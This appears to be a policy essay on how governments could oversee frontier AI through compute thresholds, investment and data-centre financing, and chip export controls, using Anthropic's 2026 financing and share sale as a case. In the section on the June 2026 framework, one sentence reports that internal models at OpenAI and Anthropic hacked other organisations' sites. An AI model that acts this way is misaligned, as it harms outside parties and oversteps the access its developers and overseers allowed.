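California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue test. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. A developer enters the lower tier as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. It must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous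 year, the developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. A separate $5 million trigger covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Revenue only separates companies that have already passed 10^26 FLOP, as the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the new threshold "revenue-based". The bill's clause on civil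 penalties covers only large developers, so a company above 10^26 FLOP with less revenue has duties but faces no fine under that clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute to train. Developers would have priced the run at average cloud rates, regardless of what they paid. At two dollars per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so the FLOP test would have decided most cases at first. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. After one doubling, the same run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill, and the effective threshold would have risen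 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A cost test therefore loosens by itself as chips get cheaper, which is an advantage only if a model of a given size also becomes less dangerous with time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same FLOP threshold. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a crude threshold does less harm when the law imposes lighter duties on the developers it covers. SB 1047 would have let the state seek damages from developers that failed to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the California State Assembly's analysis describes it as much narrower than its predecessor.

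Illinois has since passed its own law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. Congress may still override all three. A House draft from June would override state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), as would a Senate draft from September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

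### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) think lawmakers have been measuring the wrong thing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a law could count spending on compute instead, or accept either measure.

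They argue, in part, that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A rule that applies to individual models is badly suited to such cases. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would need to revise a spending threshold less often than a FLOP threshold.

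The weak point is the accounting. The sample clause covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that reason about as well as people do. A company like Meta, which uses AI both for frontier research and for targeting advertisements, could argue for years about which salaries and chips the clause covers. A company that rents chips records the whole cost as it uses them, while one that buys them can spread the cost over six years, so the same research can appear to cost quite different amounts. Using average cloud rates, as SB 1047 does, would solve that problem for compute but not for salaries.

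### Three invented companies

Imagine three companies. Goliath has $20 billion of revenue, spends $6 billion a year on AI research and has trained one huge model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of about $700 million. Thrift has $60 million of revenue and a research budget of $200 million. Its engineers have found a better training method and used it to make a model nearly as capable as Goliath's with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, at a compute cost of about $56 million. Landlord has $30 billion of revenue and owns 400,000 H100-equivalents, which it rents out, but it doesn't train any models.

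| Test | Status in December 2026 | Goliath | Thrift | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 FLOP | Applies | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53, upper tier: over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | In force | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act as amended: same test | From January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| SB 1047: over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No | No |
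| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal | Yes | No | No |

All five tests cover Goliath, but they would differ if Goliath were a new company with $10 billion from investors and no product. With no revenue, it would drop to the lower tier in California and New York, although its model would be just as dangerous. SB 1047, the Carnegie proposal and New York's original law would still cover it in full. By switching to a revenue test, New York gave up full coverage of well-funded companies that have yet to sell anything.

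Or suppose Goliath trains ten models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each and runs them as a team. No model passes 10^26 FLOP, so the American laws do not apply. The European rule covers each model, and the Carnegie proposal covers the company. According to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, a test based on one model's final training run would also have missed most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Only the European threshold covers Thrift, because its run happened to fall between the two thresholds. If its method were five times as efficient, it would need 8 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the European threshold too, so it would be covered only if the Commission designated it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider exempting small companies an advantage, because it spares start-ups a burden and saves regulators' time. That is reasonable as long as small companies cannot build the most dangerous models. But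 California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

None of the tests in the table covers Landlord. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York does not count companies that only host or license other developers' models as frontier developers. A test of revenue alone would cover Landlord, but it would also cover every large supermarket chain. There is a good reason to leave Landlord out, since it has no model to test, but its chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week, and it knows who is renting them.

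Executive Order 14110 had a separate rule for companies like Landlord. They had to report any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, if the connections between its chips were fast enough. No rule in the table replaces it. A law meant to cover Landlord needs a threshold for operations per second (FLOP/s) as well as one for total operations (FLOP).

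### Does training compute still predict capability?

The laws are based on the assumption that training a model with more compute makes it more capable. There was good evidence for this, because researchers had found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But Heim and Koessler considered compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with prediction, prediction with useful abilities, and abilities with risk.

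Better algorithms further weaken compute as a measure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and about 6 × 10^24 eight months after that, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25. The margin of error is wide, from five to 14 months, but any rate in that range would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

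There is already a real case close to Thrift's. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and its technical report gives enough detail to estimate the compute. Each fragment of text, or token, passed through 37 billion of the model's internal numbers, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per number per token:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

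That is a third of the European threshold of 10^25. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3, and reported results in mathematics and coding comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available. The estimate leaves out experiments and later training, so the true total was higher, but it would have to be three times the estimate to reach the threshold.

Sastry and his colleagues answered this sort of case by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match existing abilities, but the companies with the most compute can use the same algorithms to go further, so the most capable models will still come from a few large developers. This is convincing if the worry is about abilities nobody has seen before, but not if it is about a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, which remains dangerous even after more capable models appear.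 To keep covering models with that ability, the compute threshold would have to fall over time, and it would cover more companies every year.

Another problem is that developers now use much more compute after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for all post-training and expected the share to rise. That same month, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, "at pretraining scale".

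Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning. California and New York count both, so the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above their threshold of 10^26. The method Heim and Koessler recommended does not count both, so it would put the model well below the threshold. The states' wider count has proved the better choice.

A wider count also raises more questions about what to include. A recital to the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, while California's SB 53 does not mention it. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^25 to make the data could exceed 10^26 under the EU's method but not under a narrow reading of SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that crashes and restarts should count twice, and what to do when a model above the threshold discovers a better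 design for one below it. If lawmakers leave these questions open, companies can answer them in their own favour.

A count of training compute leaves out the compute used at inference. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers, and does better on many tasks when given more time. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as much. Training compute is the same in both cases, though the longer run may solve a problem that the shorter one doesn't. A safety test that allows little inference compute can therefore understate what the model will do for a customer who uses much more.

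Small models benefit as well. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either of OpenAI's mini models passed 10^26 FLOP. Companies still pretrain very large models and gain from it, so Caputo (2025) went too far in February 2025 in seeing increasing evidence that scaling up pretraining was ending, with serious consequences for rules built on it. But pretraining is now one of several ways to use compute to improve capability, and a law that counts only training compute leaves out inference.

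Spreading training over several sites does little to weaken the legal thresholds, because the laws count all the operations that go into a model, wherever they take place. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its new data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system, but this does not lower the FLOP total of any model it might train there. Spreading the work does make compliance harder to check. If a customer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among five cloud companies, each sees only 2 × 10^25, which is below a 10^26 reporting threshold. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but that accuracy falls when the training runs across several providers. Each provider also has records only of its own customers.

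INTELLECT-1 was the first sizeable model trained over the ordinary internet on machines with many different owners. Volunteers and companies on three continents trained it in late 2024. It had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. The methods are improving, so regulators cannot count on that gap lasting, but for now a developer near the frontier needs large sites with fast connections. Whether inspectors could find many small sites is a harder question, and it matters more to rival states than to domestic regulators.

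### A first filter

Heim and Koessler would accept many of these objections. They argued that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers and regulators would then test those models, and use the results to decide which precautions to require. Cruder measures should have lighter, more reversible consequences. EU law already treats online platforms somewhat like this. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

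They also explain why a filter should not test abilities directly. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts but can't test a model that does not exist yet, and some precautions, such as security against theft, have to be in place during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities brought a company under regulation, it would have a reason not to look for them. The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless wants Congress to order a capability-based definition that federal experts would keep up to date. Such a definition would come too late to serve as the first filter, but it could work as a second test for models the first has already identified.

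The filter argument works well for harmless models above the compute threshold, because their developers only have to do some paperwork and, in Europe, can ask to be released from the duties. It works badly for dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody carries out the second test on them. Heim and Koessler knew this and suggested a margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements after pretraining. They cited estimates that such improvements could already be worth five to 20 times as much training compute. At 20 times, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26.

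They also predicted that improvements after pretraining would not let models skip several generations, and that compute would gradually lose its connection with risk. The small reasoning models suggest that the connection has loosened faster than they expected in mathematics and in coding, which includes the skills needed for cyberattacks. Their recommendation has held up better than this forecast, because a threshold is still a sensible way to find the developers of the very largest models before training ends. But falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a developer is harmless.

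A legislature could fix much of the problem by using more than one test to decide whom to regulate. A company would be covered if it used more than 10^25 FLOP on one model or spent $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover Goliath even if it had no revenue or divided its work among many models, and the FLOP test would cover Thrift. Landlord would report its large clusters and its largest customers. Companies that pose little danger would have more paperwork, and this burden will grow as compute gets cheaper, so the FLOP test would need to carry light duties and be reviewed regularly.

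Europe and California review their thresholds differently. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's example is an argument against raising it without adding another test. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, but the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. Under the statute, the department is supposed to favour tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets those criteria better than any rival measure, so the compute threshold will probably survive. A developer that needs only a tenth of the usual compute would then remain outside the law until the legislature added another test.

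## Why is oversight hard to attach to private investment?

Europe's and California's compute thresholds take effect when a developer trains a model. By then, someone has already paid for the chips and the building, often years earlier. To act sooner, a government would have to examine the investment itself, while companies are still borrowing money and signing leases. American agencies already examine many large investments at that stage to protect investors, competition, national security or nearby residents, but almost none of them has the authority to ask what the chips will compute.

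### Following one financing

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year, and other companies did the borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings.

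The chips belong to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company that exists only to hold the assets, contracts and debts of one deal. It can borrow $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's TPU chips, which together draw more than a gigawatt, and it leases them to Anthropic for five years. Apollo (2026) announced in June that funds it manages were leading the financing, with Blackstone and a group of global banks. The lenders pay out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's rent pays them back.

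If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which designs the TPUs with Google, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most of what remains unpaid on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, and its lenders charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part, which is $24 billion. Once the company has drawn all the money, the lower rate saves up to $660 million a year on that $24 billion. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders also have the right to be repaid first. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reports that the owners have put in about $800 million in equity, roughly 2% of the total.

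The buildings are owned and financed in a similar way. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents five sites and supplies them to Anthropic. Separate project companies own the sites and have borrowed $15.2 billion to build them. At Lake Mariner in New York State, for example, the developer is TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin mining company. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses there if Fluidstack defaults. No sovereign fund appears in the published accounts of the deal, but funds owned by Singapore and Qatar bought shares in Anthropic itself in September 2025.

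Anthropic decides what the chips will compute, but it doesn't own the chips or the buildings. A gigawatt would run about a million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these could perform 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, in about three days. The table shows who could have asked about this computing capacity while the parties were arranging the deal. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

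| Party | Part in the deal | Who can reach it | What they may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI XPV Platform | Owns the chips, owes the debt | The SEC, in a narrow way | Whether it misled its lenders |
| Apollo, Blackstone | Lend | The SEC; state insurance regulators | Fund borrowing; insurers' ability to pay claims |
| Banks | Lend | Bank supervisors | Whether the bank can absorb a loss |
| Broadcom, Google | Supply chips, guarantee payments | The SEC; competition agencies | Financial risks; effects on competition |
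| Fluidstack | Rents the buildings | Competition agencies | Effects on competition |
| TeraWulf and other developers | Build and own the sites | Planning boards; environmental agencies; grid operators | Land, noise, emissions, electricity |
| Anthropic | Rents and uses everything | California, under SB 53; the SEC, once it files to sell shares | Safety plans and incidents; financial risks |

California comes closest to attaching oversight to private investment, because SB 53 requires Anthropic to report on catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. But those duties depend on the models Anthropic has trained or is training, so they would be the same without the lease.

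### What each law is looking for

Securities law protects investors by requiring companies that sell securities to the public to disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. What counts as important depends on the company's size. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google, which held about 14% of Anthropic, could include the stake in a larger total. A small fund called Destiny Tech100 had to name Anthropic because its $100 million holding mattered to its investors. Larger companies can therefore disclose less detail, while an overseer of AI would want them to disclose more. Broadcom had to report in June that it could owe up to $29 billion on the chip financing, but its note referred to Anthropic only as "a customer". Although all the companies followed the rules, an outsider had to compare several of their reports to see the whole deal.

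Bank supervisors can demand almost any document from a bank, in confidence. They use that power to check whether the bank will be repaid. An American national bank generally may not lend more than 15% of its capital to one borrower without good collateral. For a bank with $300 billion of capital, the limit is $45 billion, more than the whole chip financing. Banks can also take on risk without lending. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that J.P. Morgan issued a $1.3 billion letter of credit, a promise to pay if someone else does not, in a separate arrangement for Anthropic's computing.

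Private lenders face lighter supervision. Fund managers report their funds' borrowing to the SEC confidentially, and state regulators check that insurers can pay their policyholders. Insurers matter here because Blackstone took part through its credit and insurance business, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blackstone as Anchor Investor in $35 Billion Strategic Platform* (2026). A state regulator who doubted the resale value of used TPUs could require insurers to hold more capital against loans like these. That would raise the cost of compute and might slow construction, for reasons unrelated to what any model can do.

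Competition agencies review mergers, but investments in AI computing can fall outside that review. In the United States, a buyer must notify the agencies before acquiring voting shares or assets worth more than about $134 million, with many exceptions. Renting chips generally doesn't count as an acquisition, and the rules exempt ordinary purchases of new equipment. An investment in an AI developer can also avoid review if it carries no voting rights. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through notes that are now converting into nonvoting shares. Britain's competition authority examined that partnership in 2024 and decided it did not qualify for a merger investigation, partly because Anthropic's British revenue was too small.

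The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose conditions on a foreign purchase of an American business or recommend that the president block it. In sensitive industries, it also reviews smaller stakes that bring a board seat or access to technical secrets. CFIUS could ask who will be able to use a cluster of chips, and its conditions can bind the buyer for years. But it usually can't review a sovereign fund that takes a passive stake or lends money, or an American company that builds with American money, regardless of how many chips the company installs.

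The United States has one investment law with FLOP thresholds, and it covers money going to China. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 require Americans to report certain investments in Chinese companies that develop an AI system using more than 10^23 FLOP. The rules forbid the investment above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if the system learns mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, and they forbid it at any size if the system is intended for military use or mass surveillance. If DeepSeek's largest model had been V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an American fund could have bought a stake in the company but would have had to report the investment to the Treasury. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which added countries such as Russia and Iran and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules.

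These rules show that a government can require investors to ask about compute before they invest. Investors must make reasonable inquiries, but they mostly have to rely on the company's answers. Congress wanted to avoid funding a rival's military progress, so no similar rules apply to domestic investment. An American fund that finances a training run of 10^27 FLOP in Texas does not have to report it under these rules.

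Local officials and electricity companies have the most direct power over a new site, because it needs land, permits and large amounts of electricity. Texas, which has at least two of Anthropic's five sites, passed a law in 2025 covering new users of 75 megawatts or more on its main grid. These users must show that their plans are serious, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and accept being cut off in a grid emergency so that other customers keep their power. The law does not give the state the right to ask what a data centre's machines are training. A developer can also avoid some of these checks by generating its own power on site, though it still needs permits for the generators' exhaust.

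### What Anthropic's share sale revealed

Anthropic published its first prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Before the prospectus, outsiders had to infer the company's finances from other companies' accounts and press reports. If a prospectus can show what a frontier developer is doing with compute, this one should have.

Anthropic's capital spending would have misled a regulator about its computing capacity. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, less than Amazon spends on capital assets in a day. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Anthropic gets nearly all its capacity through contracts, which appear elsewhere in the prospectus.

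| What Anthropic reported | Amount |
|---|---|
| Property and equipment bought, January to June 2026 | $0.5 billion |
| Minimum purchase commitments at June 30 | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet started at June 30 | $321.4 billion |
| Further minimum obligations agreed after June 30 | about $245 billion |
| Estimated TPU computing for 2028–2031, outside the commitments table | $125–150 billion |
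| Purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of November 10 | $900.9 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some commitments twice. Anthropic left the total blank in its first version, and journalists arrived at different figures. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives $542 to $567 billion, while Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About half of that total is due by the end of 2030.

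Some of Anthropic's disclosure would be useful to an overseer or a rival. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, about three times the annual rate of its second-quarter compute spending, which was $5.6 billion. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

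Anthropic has disclosed roughly how it divides its compute between research and customers, which capital accounts don't show. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, which is consistent with that share. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than the whole bill and presumably includes other research costs. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the $8.9 billion bill leaves about $6.5 billion for six months, compared with the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's research compute in all of 2024.

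The split covers only past use, however. Anthropic did not have to state how it would divide the capacity it has on order, and it withheld details that would help outsiders estimate that capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the published contracts black out chip prices and the units that measure Amazon's deliveries. An SEC rule lets a company redact information that it treats as confidential and considers unimportant to investors. Anthropic's disclosures also differ from those of its partners. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the amended prospectus with the partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both. Akamai, a cloud company, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus does not mention.

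In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also found that the filing mentions extinction risk only briefly. A reader of the filing could therefore learn that automated AI research is central to a company with $900.9 billion of commitments, but not how much compute that research will receive. An investor may not need that number. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, when it would get power, and what a delay would cost. These are good questions, but they are all about whether Anthropic will be able to sell enough.

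The SEC doesn't check a company's disclosures the way a safety regulator would. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic had to publish it only because it wanted to sell shares to the public. OpenAI still hasn't published one, and its offering is expected next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

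### Why a better law would be hard to write

If Congress required every AI developer to report its capital expenditure and seek approval above $10 billion a year, Anthropic would fall far below the threshold because its leases would not count. If Congress counted leases too, the same racks of TPUs would appear as a purchase by AI XPV Platform, a lease by Anthropic, a guarantee by Broadcom and a sale by Google. A regulator who added these together would get about four times the real investment. Congress would do better to count chips or megawatts and make one party, perhaps the tenant, responsible for reporting them.

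Companies would object that such reports expose trade secrets, and a rival that knew the delivery dates could indeed guess when the next large model was coming. But Anthropic's best-informed rivals are its suppliers, so secrecy currently keeps this information from the public and regulators more effectively than from Google. Anthropic rents computers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also develop AI, and Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that the cloud companies may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use it to compete.

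Authority is also badly divided. The chip financing involves the SEC, bank supervisors, state insurance departments and competition agencies, while officials in several states oversee the buildings. Each receives information about its own part, often in confidence, and may be unable to share it. A planning board in New York, for example, probably could not refuse a permit because of a problem in an insurer's accounts.

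The timing of investment also makes oversight difficult. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and some of its power contracts run for 20 years. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts he examined. If a government later restricted what Anthropic could do with the chips, it would still owe the rent, and Apollo, Blackstone, Broadcom and Google would have reasons to oppose the restriction. Every large financing means more people would lose money if AI development slowed down.

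Most governments are trying to attract this investment. In February 2025 President Trump promised faster security reviews for investors from allied countries and faster environmental reviews for any investment above $1 billion. In July he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Most American states give data centres tax breaks. A state that asked about training runs on its permit form would worry about losing the project to a neighbour that didn't, and countries have the same worry. Money is even easier to move than a building project, because lawyers can set up a special-purpose company in another jurisdiction within days.

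### A check on models but not on money

The Trump administration has intervened much later in the process. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models before their release. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the result as a secret licensing system in practice. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese models that anyone can download were exempt. As of September, the administration had still not published the framework, and campaigners had gone to court to obtain it.

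Nothing comparable applies to investment. No agency has to approve, or even be told about, a plan to build enough capacity for the next generation of models. This is partly reasonable, because officials can test a finished model but can only guess what a building full of chips will produce. But a check before release misses any harm a model does while it is still internal. In July, according to the same think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites.

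The earlier commitments also put pressure on the later decision. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, and its obligations for the following year average about $1.4 billion a week. Those bills would still be due if an official delayed its next model. Anthropic could survive a delay, since it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale. A developer with the same commitments and less cash would have a strong argument for being allowed to release its model early.

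### Bans and abandoned reporting rules

Some politicians would rather stop construction. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025, and lawmakers in several states have proposed their own. A ban is attractive because it is easy to enforce. An inspector can see whether a data centre is under construction without knowing about FLOP or special-purpose companies.

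A ban on new data centres would probably slow AI development, but crudely. It would stop a hospital's computing as well as a frontier training run unless it included exemptions, which developers would then compete to qualify for. It would not cover existing sites. If new chips do twice as many operations per watt, an owner who refits a 100-megawatt building doubles its compute without a new building permit. Companies that already own large sites would therefore gain an advantage over those that don't. Some construction would also move elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use, and by the time it lifted the pause in 2022, developers had begun building across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, fears that politicians will panic and impose such a ban if they have prepared nothing better.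 It calls such measures potentially "draconian" because they would prevent people from using new AI capacity to solve other problems.

The United States nearly adopted a far milder measure, a reporting rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the reporting that Executive Order 14110 had called for. Companies planning to exceed the order's thresholds for training runs or clusters would have reported their plans, security and safety test results every quarter. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. In January 2024 it had also proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help hackers. The department had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it dropped the quarterly reporting rule.

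The cluster test would have covered all five sites in the Anthropic deal, as long as their chips had fast enough connections. The smallest site has 168 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for about 134,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each. Their combined peak would be 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second, above the order's threshold of 10^20. The Commerce Department would have learned who controlled each cluster, which the SEC, the banks' supervisors and the planning boards cannot require companies to disclose. It would have had no power to stop anything and would have relied on the companies' own figures. Still, an official trying to understand the build-out would have found one such report more useful than all the filings on the chip financing.

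### The case for leaving capital alone

Supporters of free investment point first to its benefits. IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and much of the new capacity will serve existing paying customers. Nobody knows in advance which data centres will produce dangerous models and which will serve customers, and many will do both. An official who had to approve investments would sometimes refuse harmless ones and more often delay them.

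Control over finance would also invite abuse. A government that decides who may borrow for chips can reward friendly companies or deny funding to critics, and call either a safety decision. This is a concrete worry under the June framework because outsiders cannot read its rules or tell whether officials apply them equally. IFP asks that any new measure avoid creating an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A limit on outside finance would concentrate power in this way. It would fall hardest on Anthropic, a challenger that depends on outside finance, while Google and Amazon could still pay for most of their data centres from their own operations.

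The argument that investors already provide enough discipline is weaker, because investors watch for losses and a dangerous model may be very profitable. Investors do punish companies. Chittum reports that Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its third-quarter results missed forecasts and showed how much it was spending on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for revenue near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. But investors don't seem close to running out of money. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term, and Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

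The arguments about growth and abuse are strong reasons not to let officials choose which data centres get built, but much weaker reasons not to require reporting. A tenant could tell one agency, in confidence, how many chips it will control, where they are and roughly how it plans to divide them between research and customers. The report could leak, and the plans could change after filing, but the tenant already has to work out most of this before it signs the lease. Even IFP, which wants Congress to make data centres easier to build, recommends that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold.

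## What have chip export controls done to the US–China race?

The United States places few requirements on investors who finance AI chips at home, but since October 2022 it has restricted which chips China may buy. It does this through export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. These controls are the main existing case of one state using compute governance on a competitor, and after four years there is some evidence of their effects.

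### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. It rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 (1,000 × 16). A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP, which avoids confusion over number formats.

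The October 2022 rules restricted chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, but only if they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. The bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023, which ended H800 sales. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision a few months later.

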